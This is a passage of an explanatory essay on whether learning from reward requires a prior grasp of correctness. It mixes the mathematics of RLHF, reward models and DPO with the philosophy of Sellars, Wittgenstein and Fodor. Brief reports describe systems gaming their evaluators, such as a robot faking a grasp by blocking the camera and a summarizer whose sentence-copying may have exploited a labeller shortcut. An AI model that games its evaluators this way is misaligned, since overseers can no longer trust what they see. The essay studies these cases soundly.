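# Whether learning from reward signals presupposes a prior grasp of correctness

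## What would it mean to grasp correctness before being rewarded for it?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system produces outputs, receives a number for each, and changes so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. Developers of large language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, use it late in training to help turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions or solves problems. People often describe this as rewarding the model for correct answers, which suggests a pupil who already knows that sums have right and wrong answers and only needs marks to do better. Whether learning from reward requires such knowledge is a question for philosophy as well as machine learning, and the answer depends heavily on what that knowledge is taken to be.

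For example, someone asks a model who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produces two answers, one naming George W. Bush and the other Bill Clinton, and a person marks the Bush answer as better. Training then adjusts the model so that it names Bush more often when asked again.

The common account of this episode is that the model already understood which answer was correct, and the reward taught it to give that answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, argues for a version of this account. It holds that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user wanted, so a supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows".

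On the rival account, the reward produced whatever sense of correctness the model has. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defends this view in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton argues that a system that only imitates text has no goal, and that without a goal there is no right thing for it to say. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". He therefore rejects the idea that imitation gives a model prior knowledge of what is correct, since prior knowledge has to be a hint about some truth and imitation supplies no such truth. Patel suggests to him that imitation gives models a starting point from which they get answers right some of the time, and that learning from experience can build on that. This position is more modest than the common account,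 because getting an answer right some of the time requires much less than understanding that it is right.

### Two learners

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, without any reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, shows how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base gave Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped. The pretrained model could therefore produce the right name before any reward, but it produced much else too, and nothing in its continuation marked the name as the part that answers a question.

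The policy is the model that produces outputs and is then changed by reward. The reward signal is the number it receives for an output. Developers call a reward verifiable when a simple check can compute it, by comparing the output with a known answer or running a piece of code against tests. No such check exists for the kindness of a tone or the quality of a poem, so developers collect preference labels, each recording which of two outputs a judge preferred. Judges cannot read everything a policy produces in training, so a second network, the reward model, scores the outputs instead. Developers fit it to the labels using a loss that falls as the preferred output's score rises above the other's.

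Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that a reward model plays the role that the environment plays in ordinary reinforcement learning. A game awards points by fixed rules, but a reward model has to be trained on people's preferences. A less common type, the outcome reward model, learns from labels of correct and incorrect instead, and estimates how likely a solution is to end in the right answer.

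The presidential case therefore involves two learners if a reward model supplies the score. The reward model learns from the person's verdict, and the policy learns only from the reward model's scores. "The model understood which answer was correct" could be a claim about either learner, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Developers usually build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding a small layer that outputs a single number, so both learners have already been pretrained when they receive their first label or score.

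Suppose that, for one question, the policy names Bush with probability p and Clinton with probability 1 − p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z is the only number that training can adjust. If Bush earns a reward of 1 and Clinton 0, the average reward is p, which rises with z at the rate p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 for a policy that names each equally often. For a policy that names Clinton nine times in ten, it is 0.09, which is smaller but still positive, so training moves the policy towards Bush. The rate is zero only when p is one, because the policy already names Bush every time, or when p is zero, because it never gives the rewarded answer. The policy must therefore give the correct answer occasionally, but it does not have to favour that answer before training. A higher starting probability still helps, since the first update is about ninety times as strong when p starts at 0.1 as when it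 starts at 0.001.

### Three senses of grasping correctness

In the weakest sense, a grasp of correctness is discrimination, which means responding differently to correct and incorrect outputs. Discrimination requires very little. A lump of iron has no concept of dampness, but as the philosopher Robert Brandom (2008) points out in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, it sorts its surroundings into kinds by rusting in some and not in others.

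A more demanding sense of grasping correctness is having internal information about it, meaning an internal state that tracks whether an output is correct and that an observer could read out or the system could use. Tracking requires more than a lucky correlation. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, and in one batch the long answers happen to be the correct ones. The model discriminates in that batch, since correct answers get high scores and incorrect ones get low scores. But it lacks internal information about correctness, because its internal state follows length, so it would also give high scores to long incorrect answers.

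The strongest sense is normative understanding, which means treating one's own output as something that can be right or wrong by a standard. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes norm conformance from norm participation. A captioning system that outputs "there is a tiger" when shown tigers conforms to a norm, but for Schlangen, being right very often does not make it a participant. A speaker who participates in the norm can also offer it as a reason, answer a challenge ("tigers have stripes, leopards have spots") or dispute whether the norm deserves acceptance.

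An outcome reward model has internal information about correctness, but not normative understanding, if its estimates stay accurate on new problems, including ones where length and style don't indicate whether a solution is correct. It only outputs a probability. It cannot defend that number or treat it as a mistake when someone points out an error, and it did not produce the solutions it scores. Brandom describes a similar case, in which a wand's handle lights up at things that are "grivey". The wand's owner could learn to apply the word without error and still not know what she had found out about anything, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. On Brandom's view, describing something, as opposed to labelling it, requires a grasp of what follows from the description.

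Some recent experiments bear on whether language models have this last kind of grasp. In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues placed a newcomer model in a debate among models that enforced an arbitrary unstated norm, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer that broke the norm received only the reply "No response." Newcomers with only a memory of earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the norm. Adding components for inferring norms helped, but the newcomers then also copied the others' incidental quirks, and kept doing so when the experimenters penalised it. In one example, the norm required a single symbol, but the newcomer inferred a rule that required the symbol and three markers that nobody enforced. *NormGym* (2026), a different test of norm learning, gave a similar result. Of the rules that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at the end, 34 per cent were correct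 or partly correct.

These failures are relevant because a large part of recognising a standard as a standard is distinguishing what a group requires from what its members merely happen to do. However, they involve new and deliberately pointless norms, picked up during interaction rather than through reward training. A model could do badly with such norms and still treat its arithmetic as answerable to a standard.

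### Agreement with judges and accord with a rule

"Correct" is also ambiguous about the standard, because it can mean either that judges agree or that an output accords with a rule. Judges agree when they give the same verdict on the same case, as when three people all prefer the Clinton answer, even though that answer is wrong. An output accords with a rule when it is what the rule requires, whoever judges it. A single dissenting judge who preferred the Bush answer would be choosing the output that accords with the rule, even though the other judges disagreed with her.

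Preference labels record verdicts, so at most they can directly show agreement. Often the verdicts are not even about correctness. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of a judge who prefers an answer that mentions the Eiffel Tower as well as Paris to one that says only "Paris", though both name the same city. He says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, and he leaves open whether disagreement among labellers is noise or information. Sometimes people disagree about which rule applies. Schlangen recalls that in 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, though botanically they are fruit. Labelling "a tomato is a fruit" as correct presupposes a choice between those standards.

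The distinction can be tested in experiments. Burns and colleagues trained small models on true labels, had them label new examples, with some mistakes, and then trained much larger models on those labels. A large model that learned only to agree with its supervisor would have reproduced the supervisor's mistakes. To measure the improvement, they divided the large model's gain over its supervisor by the gain the same model makes when trained on true labels. Pure imitation scores 0, and matching the model trained on true labels scores 1. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80 per cent when the training objective included a term that encouraged confident predictions.

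So a model trained to agree with a judge can give more accurate answers than the judge, and the natural explanation is something the large model learned in pretraining. But Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text already contained human-level performance on such tasks, which may make that performance unusually easy to bring out. Recovery was also poor on ChatGPT's preference data, the setting closest to an actual reward model. The reference labels there are people's preferences, so even the ceiling measures agreement with those preferences.

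### What "presuppose" might mean

The claim that learning from reward presupposes a grasp of correctness can be read as empirical or conceptual. An empirical claim would be like saying that knowing Spanish makes Portuguese quicker to learn, where a study could measure by how much. A conceptual claim would be like saying that a person can't learn to castle without learning any chess, which we know without a study because castling is a move in chess.

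The empirical version of the claim is that a prior grasp of correctness makes learning from reward faster or better. The evidence so far supports some version of this but does not show how much of the final ability was there at the start. Lambert describes an "elicitation theory", on which the later stages of training extract abilities that the pretrained model already has, but he expects it to hold only where those stages use little computation. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, an early model trained heavily on verifiable rewards, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and the share devoted to later stages has been growing across the field. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves, for a simplified two-layer reward model, that labels from a weaker model are enough for the network to learn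 the task efficiently if pretraining has organised its representations in a suitable way. Even then, the network acquires the particular feature it needs only during this training, and the proof leaves open whether a network without suitable representations would fail.

The conceptual version of the claim is that learning is impossible or unintelligible without a prior grasp of correctness, because a learner who could not recognise a correction as a correction would seem to need the lesson before receiving it. Measuring how quickly learners learn cannot settle this. A single clear case of learning without that grasp would refute the claim of impossibility, but a defender can always reply that the learner did not really learn what is correct. Brandom leaves it to scientists to investigate how a cognitive trick is done and to philosophers to investigate what counts as doing it. His own ordering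 of abilities helps the defender less than one might expect, because in it the sophisticated uses of concepts presuppose the primitive ones and not the reverse, so a learner could begin with mere labelling.

Whether learning from reward presupposes a grasp of correctness depends largely on what "grasp" means. If it means the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, the learner does not need it beforehand. Something has to make that distinction, but it can be a judge or an answer key. The arithmetic above shows that a policy moves towards the rewarded answer even if it starts with no preference or prefers the wrong answer. The reward model can likewise start with scores unrelated to the labels, provided that it can tell one text from another.

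If grasping correctness means having internal information about it, the conceptual claim looks weak for the same reason, and the empirical claim becomes the interesting one. Whether the empirical claim is true may well differ between the two learners, and between arithmetic and poetry.

Neither learner's update uses normative understanding, so anyone who thinks such understanding is necessary has to hold that reward training, however successful, produces correct answers without teaching the model what correctness is. That position is coherent, and it moves the required understanding to the person who preferred the Bush answer or to whoever wrote the answer key. Those people had to know what a right answer was before the training started.

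## How does a reward model learn from preference labels?

A reward model learns by predicting which of two outputs a person chose. Developers give the policy a prompt, sample two outputs from it and have a person pick the better one. The reward model scores both outputs, and a formula turns the two scores into a probability that the person would pick the one she did. Training adjusts the reward model to raise this probability.

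In the presidential case, the preference label contains the question, the two answers and the labeller's choice of the Bush answer, but no reason for that choice. Labellers often rank more than two outputs at once, because reading the prompt takes most of the effort. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models, reports that labellers ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 preference labels, one for each pair.

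Developers could instead ask for a mark out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried this first in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models. They found that two good labellers would use the scale differently, and that marks drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's changing outputs. Choices between outputs don't require a common scale, but they carry less information than marks.

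### One label, one update

The formula that connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the probability of choosing one item over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item three times as strong as its rival wins 75 per cent of comparisons. Strengths have to be positive, so developers write each as e^r, where the score r can be any number. As Lambert shows, the probability then depends only on the gap between the scores:

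P(preferred over rejected) = sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is close to zero when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the person made, and it grows large as that probability approaches zero. Minimising the average loss over all the labels means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

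Suppose an untrained reward model gives the Bush answer 0.2 and the Clinton answer 0.5, and the labeller prefers Bush. The gap, Bush's score minus Clinton's, is −0.3, so the predicted probability of her choice is about 0.43 and the loss is about 0.85. Increasing the gap lowers the loss at a rate of one minus that probability, or about 0.57. If training could move the two scores freely, a step size of 0.5 would raise the Bush answer to about 0.49 and lower the Clinton answer to about 0.21. The predicted probability of her choice would then rise to about 0.57, and the loss would fall to about 0.57.

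The push shrinks as the predictions improve, so a reward model learns most from the choices it predicts worst. The push would be only 0.05 if the Bush answer already led by 3, but 0.95 if it trailed by 3.

In a real network, the same weights determine the score of every text, so training cannot change the scores of only two answers. An update that favours the Bush answer will also favour other answers that resemble it in whatever features the network uses. This is how a reward model learns to score outputs that no labeller has seen. However, a single label does not determine which features the network will learn to reward, since the Bush answer may differ from the Clinton answer in length and tone as well as in the name.

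### What the labels leave open

Adding the same constant to every score has no effect on training. If the two answers scored 100.2 and 100.5 instead of 0.2 and 0.5, the gap would still be −0.3, so the probability, the loss and the push would stay the same. InstructGPT's developers used this freedom to shift all the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, because the loss only compares outputs for the same prompt.

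So no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the policy had named Bill Clinton in one answer and Al Gore in the other, a labeller who had to choose would still have produced a preference label, and the reward model would have learned to score one wrong answer above the other. The preferred wrong answer could easily score higher than a correct answer to a different question.

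An outcome reward model, which learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect, does have such a boundary. It applies the sigmoid to a single score and treats the result as the probability that the answer is correct. A score of zero therefore means 50 per cent, and adding a constant to every score would change every prediction. Some developers instead pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and record the correct one as preferred, which Lambert counts as ordinary Bradley–Terry training. An answer key then supplies the labels, but the reward model still learns only which of two outputs to score higher.

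The Bradley–Terry loss contains two scores and a record of which output the labeller chose, with no term for correctness. If she had chosen the Clinton answer, the same formula would have pushed the scores the other way, with a gradient of magnitude 0.43 instead of 0.57. The loss also has no term for agreement between labellers. One person's labels are enough to train a reward model, and when labellers disagree, each choice enters the loss as a separate term.

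Correctness can still influence the labels through the labellers and their instructions. InstructGPT's developers told labellers to consider truthfulness, but during training they prioritised helpfulness to the user when the aims conflicted. In the final evaluations they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but using that instruction in training would not have changed the formula.

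Labellers can also depart from their instructions. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of several summaries and told them to penalise inaccuracy. The resulting policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. Copying was a fairly good sign of accuracy. In samples of 30, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each from the original language model. But the reward model learned only from the labels, which would have looked the same whether people were choosing accurate summaries or copied sentences.

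### Why the reward model starts as a language model

When developers build a reward model from a pretrained language model, they replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Ziegler and colleagues started from a language model because the reward model "needs to understand language". Their language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, represented a text as 1,280 numbers, and the new layer multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results. The weights started random, so the first scores had no systematic relation to what labellers preferred. When the researchers collected fresh labels during policy training, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and a new random layer.

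The stated reason for starting from a language model is that the reward model needs to read the outputs, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing which outputs are better. A network that could not tell "happy" from "unhappy" would have trouble learning that labellers prefer happy endings. Even if it can tell them apart, it still has to learn which to score higher, and it could learn the opposite preference from the opposite labels. The language model may also bring in values it picked up from its training text, but the stated reason does not depend on this.

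The small number of labels that Ziegler and colleagues needed to teach style suggests that pretraining had already supplied much of what the reward model needed. On two tasks that involved continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to produce a policy whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerful text and 86 per cent for vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues note that earlier language models could already learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples, which might explain why style needed so little data. This supports the empirical version of the claim that learning from reward presupposes a prior grasp of correctness, at least if "grasp" means having useful internal information. It cannot show that such information is necessary, because every reward model in the study started from a language model.

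### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Two years earlier, Christiano and colleagues had trained reward models without any language data. In one task, they taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, for which no ready-made reward existed. The reward model averaged the predictions of three small networks, each with two layers of 64 units. The networks had no pretraining, and their input was readings from the simulated robot and the robot's actions.

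A person watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and chose the better one, called them equally good, or said she could not compare them. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the sum of those scores replaced r in the Bradley–Terry formula. A tie counted as half a choice for each clip, and the researchers discarded pairs she could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so that one careless choice could not outweigh a large gap in scores.

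The policy also started untrained. As OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains, it began by moving at random, and people compared the movements it produced. Simulated episodes often end when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so Christiano and colleagues removed this hint by preventing episodes from ending early. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

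The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it, so the backflip is a demonstration rather than a measurement. But they also ran eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the learner. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. Comparisons made by people were 50% to 100% as efficient as comparisons computed from the true reward, except on one task where people did better.

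Before its first label, the backflip reward model had no normative understanding and no internal information about whether a movement was a good backflip. It also couldn't discriminate between good and bad backflips except by accident, because its random weights gave clips different scores that were unrelated to what the person wanted. Learning from preference labels therefore doesn't generally require a prior grasp of correctness in any of these three senses. The same is true for the policy, which started with random movements and ended with backflips.

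A defender of the conceptual version can still reply that the networks only learned to match the choices of a person who already had the standard. OpenAI similarly notes that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of which behaviour looks correct. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object only appeared to do so, by putting its hand between the object and the camera.

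A more practical reservation is that backflips are easy to describe in terms of the readings the network received. When OpenAI's researchers wrote a backflip reward by hand, they needed only a few lines of code, which combined backward rotation with height and some other quantities. No comparable measurement of a text gives its accuracy. The result doesn't suggest that 900 comparisons would be enough for a network that had not been trained on any text, and a reward model that scores text may well need language pretraining in practice. In that case, though, the model needs a way to represent the differences between texts beforehand, and it can still learn from the labels which differences matter.

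Christiano and colleagues also found that a reward model can be wrong about behaviour that people have not compared. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training helped to prevent this. Developers of language models also limit how far the policy can move from the outputs used to train the reward model.

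### How the scores reach the policy

A policy that maximised its average score without constraint would produce only the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly. With imperfect scores, the result can be gibberish. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to write cheerful text without constraint, it produced phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

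Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. The penalty compares the policy with the base model, meaning the model as it was just before reward training. For each output, it is β times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the base probability, where β is a number that developers choose. The average of that logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy that best balances reward against drift has a simple form:

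best probability of an output = base probability × exp(r/β) / Z,

where r is the output's score and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. The quantity that training maximises turns out to equal a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and this target. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no policy can do better than the target itself.

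Suppose the base model names Clinton with probability 0.9 and Bush with probability 0.1, the reward model scores the Bush answer 2 points higher, and β is 1. With Clinton's score set to 0 and Bush's to 2, the products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.55 for Clinton and 0.45 for Bush. So even the best policy gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, although a 2-point gap corresponds to a predicted 88 per cent chance that a person prefers the Bush answer. If β is 0.5, the penalty is weaker and Bush's share rises to about 0.86.

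The trained policy's behavior therefore depends on the base model's behavior as well as on the scores. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates it. This prior is a distribution over texts, not an opinion about who was president. The figure of 0.9 is how often the base model produces the Clinton answer, and it would be the same whether the model had information about the presidency or was repeating a common phrase.

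An output with a base probability of zero stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies that probability. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. With β at 1, an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts would need a reward about 14 points higher than the alternatives to reach even odds. The formula also describes only the best possible policy. In practice, such a rare answer may never be rewarded, because training may never sample it. Even for ordinary outputs, Ziegler and colleagues found that their policies were still well short of the optimum after two million samples, though more training closed most of the gap.

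This is the same condition that came out of the arithmetic of a single policy update: the policy must sometimes give the right answer. It doesn't even require the policy to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that named presidents at random would meet it, as long as Bush was on its list.

A programming error shows that the update draws on little besides the reward. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, while a matching error in the drift penalty kept the text fluent. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy quickly learned to write only those, however innocent the opening. The training procedure worked exactly as it would have with the correct sign, and the researchers, who were asleep, did not notice the problem until the run had finished.

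### Doing without a separate reward model

Inverting the formula for the best policy recovers the scores from the policy's probabilities. If a policy is the best one for some set of scores, the score of an output is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its base probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the example, Bush's probability rose from 0.1 to about 0.45, which gives a logarithm of 1.51, and Clinton's fell from 0.9 to about 0.55, which gives −0.49. The difference is 2, the lead that the reward model gave to the Bush answer.

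Rafailov and colleagues used this to remove the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, puts the recovered scores into the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant, which would take a great deal of computation to calculate, cancels because the loss depends only on the gap between two scores. The loss then involves only the policy, the base model and the labels, so developers can train the policy directly on people's choices. Each update makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. As in reward model training, the update is stronger when the scores put the pair in the wrong order. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the method's summaries to ones written by people about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Those experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which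 is small by current standards.

The two learners in the presidential case then become one, since the person's verdict acts directly on the policy. Under the formula in Rafailov and colleagues' paper, a pretrained model starts with no ranking of answers, although the subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, could suggest that training only uncovers a ranking already there. Before the first update, the policy and the base model are identical, so they give each output the same probability, and the logarithm of the ratio is zero. A model that names Clinton nine times in ten and one that names Bush nine times in ten therefore both start with a recovered score of zero for each answer, and the first label gives both the same push on the gap between those scores.

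## Must a learner know what counts as right before it can be corrected?

The backflip networks learned from people's choices without any prior grasp of what a good backflip was. A defender of the conceptual claim can reply that the networks only formed a habit, because nobody can correct a learner that does not recognise a correction as one. The case for this reply rests on three arguments, which philosophers developed long before anyone trained a language model, mostly by asking how a child could learn a first language.

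1. Learning a language seems to mean learning to obey its rules. But people state rules in a language, so a learner would have to understand one language before she could learn another. Wilfrid Sellars set out this regress.
2. A teacher who points at something and names it can explain a word only to someone who can already wonder what he is pointing at. A child who learned every word this way would have to be able to think before she could speak. Ludwig Wittgenstein found this picture in Augustine's account of his own childhood.
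3. Learning a concept seems to mean guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. But nobody can make a guess without the concepts it contains, so the learner would already need the concept she is trying to learn. Jerry Fodor concluded that nobody learns concepts at all.

Only Fodor accepted the conclusion of his argument. Sellars and Wittgenstein thought its starting point was wrong, and both replaced it with an account of training.

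### A regress of rules

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars derives an infinite regress from the plausible thought that learning to use a language is learning to obey the rules for its expressions. Obeying a rule involves understanding it and acting on it. A rule for using the word "red" has to mention that word, so it belongs to a second language, used to talk about the first. The learner must therefore have learned the second language already. If she learned that one by obeying its rules too, she needed a third language in which to understand them, and so on.

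By the same regress, reward training could never start if a policy had to understand a rule before reward could teach it to follow that rule. To learn the rule "name whoever held the office in that year", the policy would first have to learn the words in it. If reward taught it those words, it would already have needed to understand the rules for using them.

One solution is to require only that the learner conform to the rules, which means doing what they say for whatever reason. A toddler who pushes a pawn forward one square has conformed to the rules of chess. Sellars thought this was too weak, because it is no accident that a competent speaker's words fit the rules, so he added a third possibility, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. For example, a bee returning from a clover field performs a dance that shows other bees where the clover is. The bee has no plan of the dance in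 mind, but each turn still occurs because of its place in the dance, since bees that danced this way were more likely to survive.

Training, like natural selection, can produce behaviour that fits a pattern without the learner having to intend it. In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Sellars describes behaviour that fits a pattern because someone reinforced the responses that fitted it and discouraged those that did not. His description applies almost literally to reward training.

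On Sellars's view, the trainer needs to know the rule, but the learner doesn't. In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), he distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. For example, a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour. This implies that somebody ought to wind and repair the clock, even though the clock itself can't follow instructions. Similarly, a child ought to say "red" when she sees red things in good light, and her parents can act on this rule without her knowing it.

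The child's parents had to learn the language too, and Sellars answers that trainees grow up to be trainers. Once a child can speak, she can learn to state the rules her speech already fits, then apply them when she teaches someone else. This reverses the order that produced the regress, because she conforms to the rules before she can obey them. This account does not explain the first speakers, who had no trainers. The bees show that a pattern can arise without a trainer, but then it is unclear who has the rule that would make a particular dance right or wrong.

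### Augustine's child

In the *Confessions*, Augustine says he learned to speak by watching adults name things and move towards them, until he understood what each word stood for. Wittgenstein opens his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with this passage. In §32 he objects that Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a foreign country and already had a language, "only not this one".

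Pointing is ambiguous. If a teacher points at two nuts and says "two", the pupil might think the word names those nuts or their colour. A traveller can consider these possibilities and ask the speaker what he meant. An infant can't, unless it has an inner language in which to ask itself the question. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg (2020) finds the same criticism in Wittgenstein's earlier *Brown Book*. She quotes his remark that people wrongly imagine a child who wonders in a private language whether the teacher wants it to continue or to repeat what he said.

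Wittgenstein replies in §5 that the early teaching of language is "not explanation, but training". In §6 he describes children who learn to carry out certain actions, to use words as they do so and to react to the words of others. In §208 he considers how to teach the words "same" and "regular" to someone who lacks these concepts. The teacher shows the pupil the same colours and shapes, has him find and produce them, and gets him to continue patterns of dots, encouraging some attempts and rejecting others. Wittgenstein adds that the teacher communicates no less than he knows himself, so the pupil is not guessing at something the teacher has kept back.

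Some later readers of Wittgenstein attribute understanding to the learner. John McDowell describes a person who writes 1002 after 1000 as putting into practice her understanding of the instruction "add 2". Ginsborg objects that Wittgenstein is describing a pupil who is still being taught. The teacher first guides the pupil's hand as he copies the numerals from 0 to 9, and introduces signs such as "+1" only after the pupil can write out the numbers, so at the earlier stage the pupil has no instruction to understand. Wittgenstein's simplest example is a game in which one person claps whenever the other does. Ginsborg points out that a one-year-old can learn this before anyone could plausibly say that she has the concept of clapping.

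Training requires the learner to react to it in roughly the way that other people do. In §185 Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who adds two correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil believes he is going on in the same way, and repeating the old examples does not help. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. A teacher could not train such a person by pointing, at least not in the usual way. When Wittgenstein asks in §211 how a pupil can know how to continue a pattern by himself, he replies, "Well, how do *I* know?" The reaction that training requires is not knowledge of what is right, and a learner can have it without being able to wonder about anything.

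A preference label is as ambiguous as the teacher's pointing, since it doesn't record why the labeller chose one answer over the other. The network's existing way of representing text determines how much credit each difference between the answers gets, much as the pupil's natural reaction determines what he takes from the pointing. On Augustine's picture, the reward model would instead have to ask itself which difference the labeller had in mind.

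### Is adjusting weights a way of testing hypotheses?

In *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* (2021), the philosopher Tim Thornton sets out Fodor's argument from *LOT2* (2008). In Thornton's account, Fodor assumes that concept learning is a rational process, unlike getting a concept from a pill or a blow to the head. He then claims that the only plausible process of this kind is forming and testing hypotheses. To learn the concept green, a learner would have to confirm that it applies to all and only green things. But she could not even consider that hypothesis if she lacked the concept green, so confirming it cannot be how she got the concept. Fodor also believed that thinkers build their thoughts out of mental symbols, but Thornton shows that the argument requires only that a learner be able to think the hypothesis she is testing.

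The argument would apply to reward training if adjusting a network's weights were a way of testing hypotheses. But a network can learn to pick out green things without representing any hypothesis about them, even though machine learning researchers often talk as if training tested hypotheses. They call the set of functions a network could compute its hypothesis space, and Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as evidence in their Bayesian account of reward training.

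Suppose a detector receives two readings from an object, one for red light and one for green. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results, and applies the sigmoid function to get a probability that people call the object green. Both weights start at zero, so it gives every object a probability of 0.5. A teacher shows it a leaf with readings of 0.1 for red and 0.9 for green, and labels it "green". With a step size of 1, training changes the weights to 0.05 and 0.45. Then the teacher shows it a brick with readings of 0.9 and 0.1, and labels it "not green". The weights become about −0.42 and 0.40. The detector now gives a probability of about 0.56 to a lime that was not in its training, with readings of 0.2 and 0.8, and about 0.43 to a cherry, with readings of 0.8 and 0.1.

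The detector contains two numerical weights, which training adjusts slightly after each example. It never contains the claim that "green" applies to green things, and it does not compare rival claims or keep a list of rejected ones. If the teacher had reversed both labels, the weights would have come out with opposite signs, and the same detector would have learned to pick out red things.

One of the detector's inputs measures green light, and a defender of Fodor could say that the detector therefore had the concept all along. But a digital camera also measures green light without having beliefs, and on Fodor's own view a concept is something that can be part of a belief. The input also had no special connection with the word before training, because its weight was zero. Networks with more layers can also learn to respond to combinations that no single input measures.

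The defender has a better point about the detector's range. Because the detector only adds up weighted readings, it can never learn to pick out objects for which exactly one of the two readings is high. Every network's design sets limits of this kind before training begins, and in that sense training produces only what was available from the start. But an answer can be available without being represented. A lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and knowing that one of them opens it doesn't tell anyone which one. The detector gets the missing information from the labels. Its range does presuppose some assumptions about what might be worth learning, since whoever built it must have expected colour to matter more than weight or smell, but those assumptions do not include the answer.

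Fodor could also accept all this and deny that the detector learned anything. On his first premise, a process that does not involve hypotheses is not learning, just as taking a pill or being hit on the head is not. This seems to leave out an important difference, since a pill has the same effect whatever the evidence, but the detector's weights depend on which objects the teacher labelled green. If "learning" means only the explicit testing of hypotheses, then reward training is not learning, but this would not limit what it can achieve or give any reason to think that a network needs a grasp of correctness before reward can change its answers.

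### Does reinforcement produce more than habit?

These replies explain how a learner can learn to give the right responses without first knowing what is right. They would explain a trained parrot's responses equally well, but most people think that a child who learns to count ends up with more than a parrot does. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, tries to explain the difference without assuming that the child understands the rule from the start.

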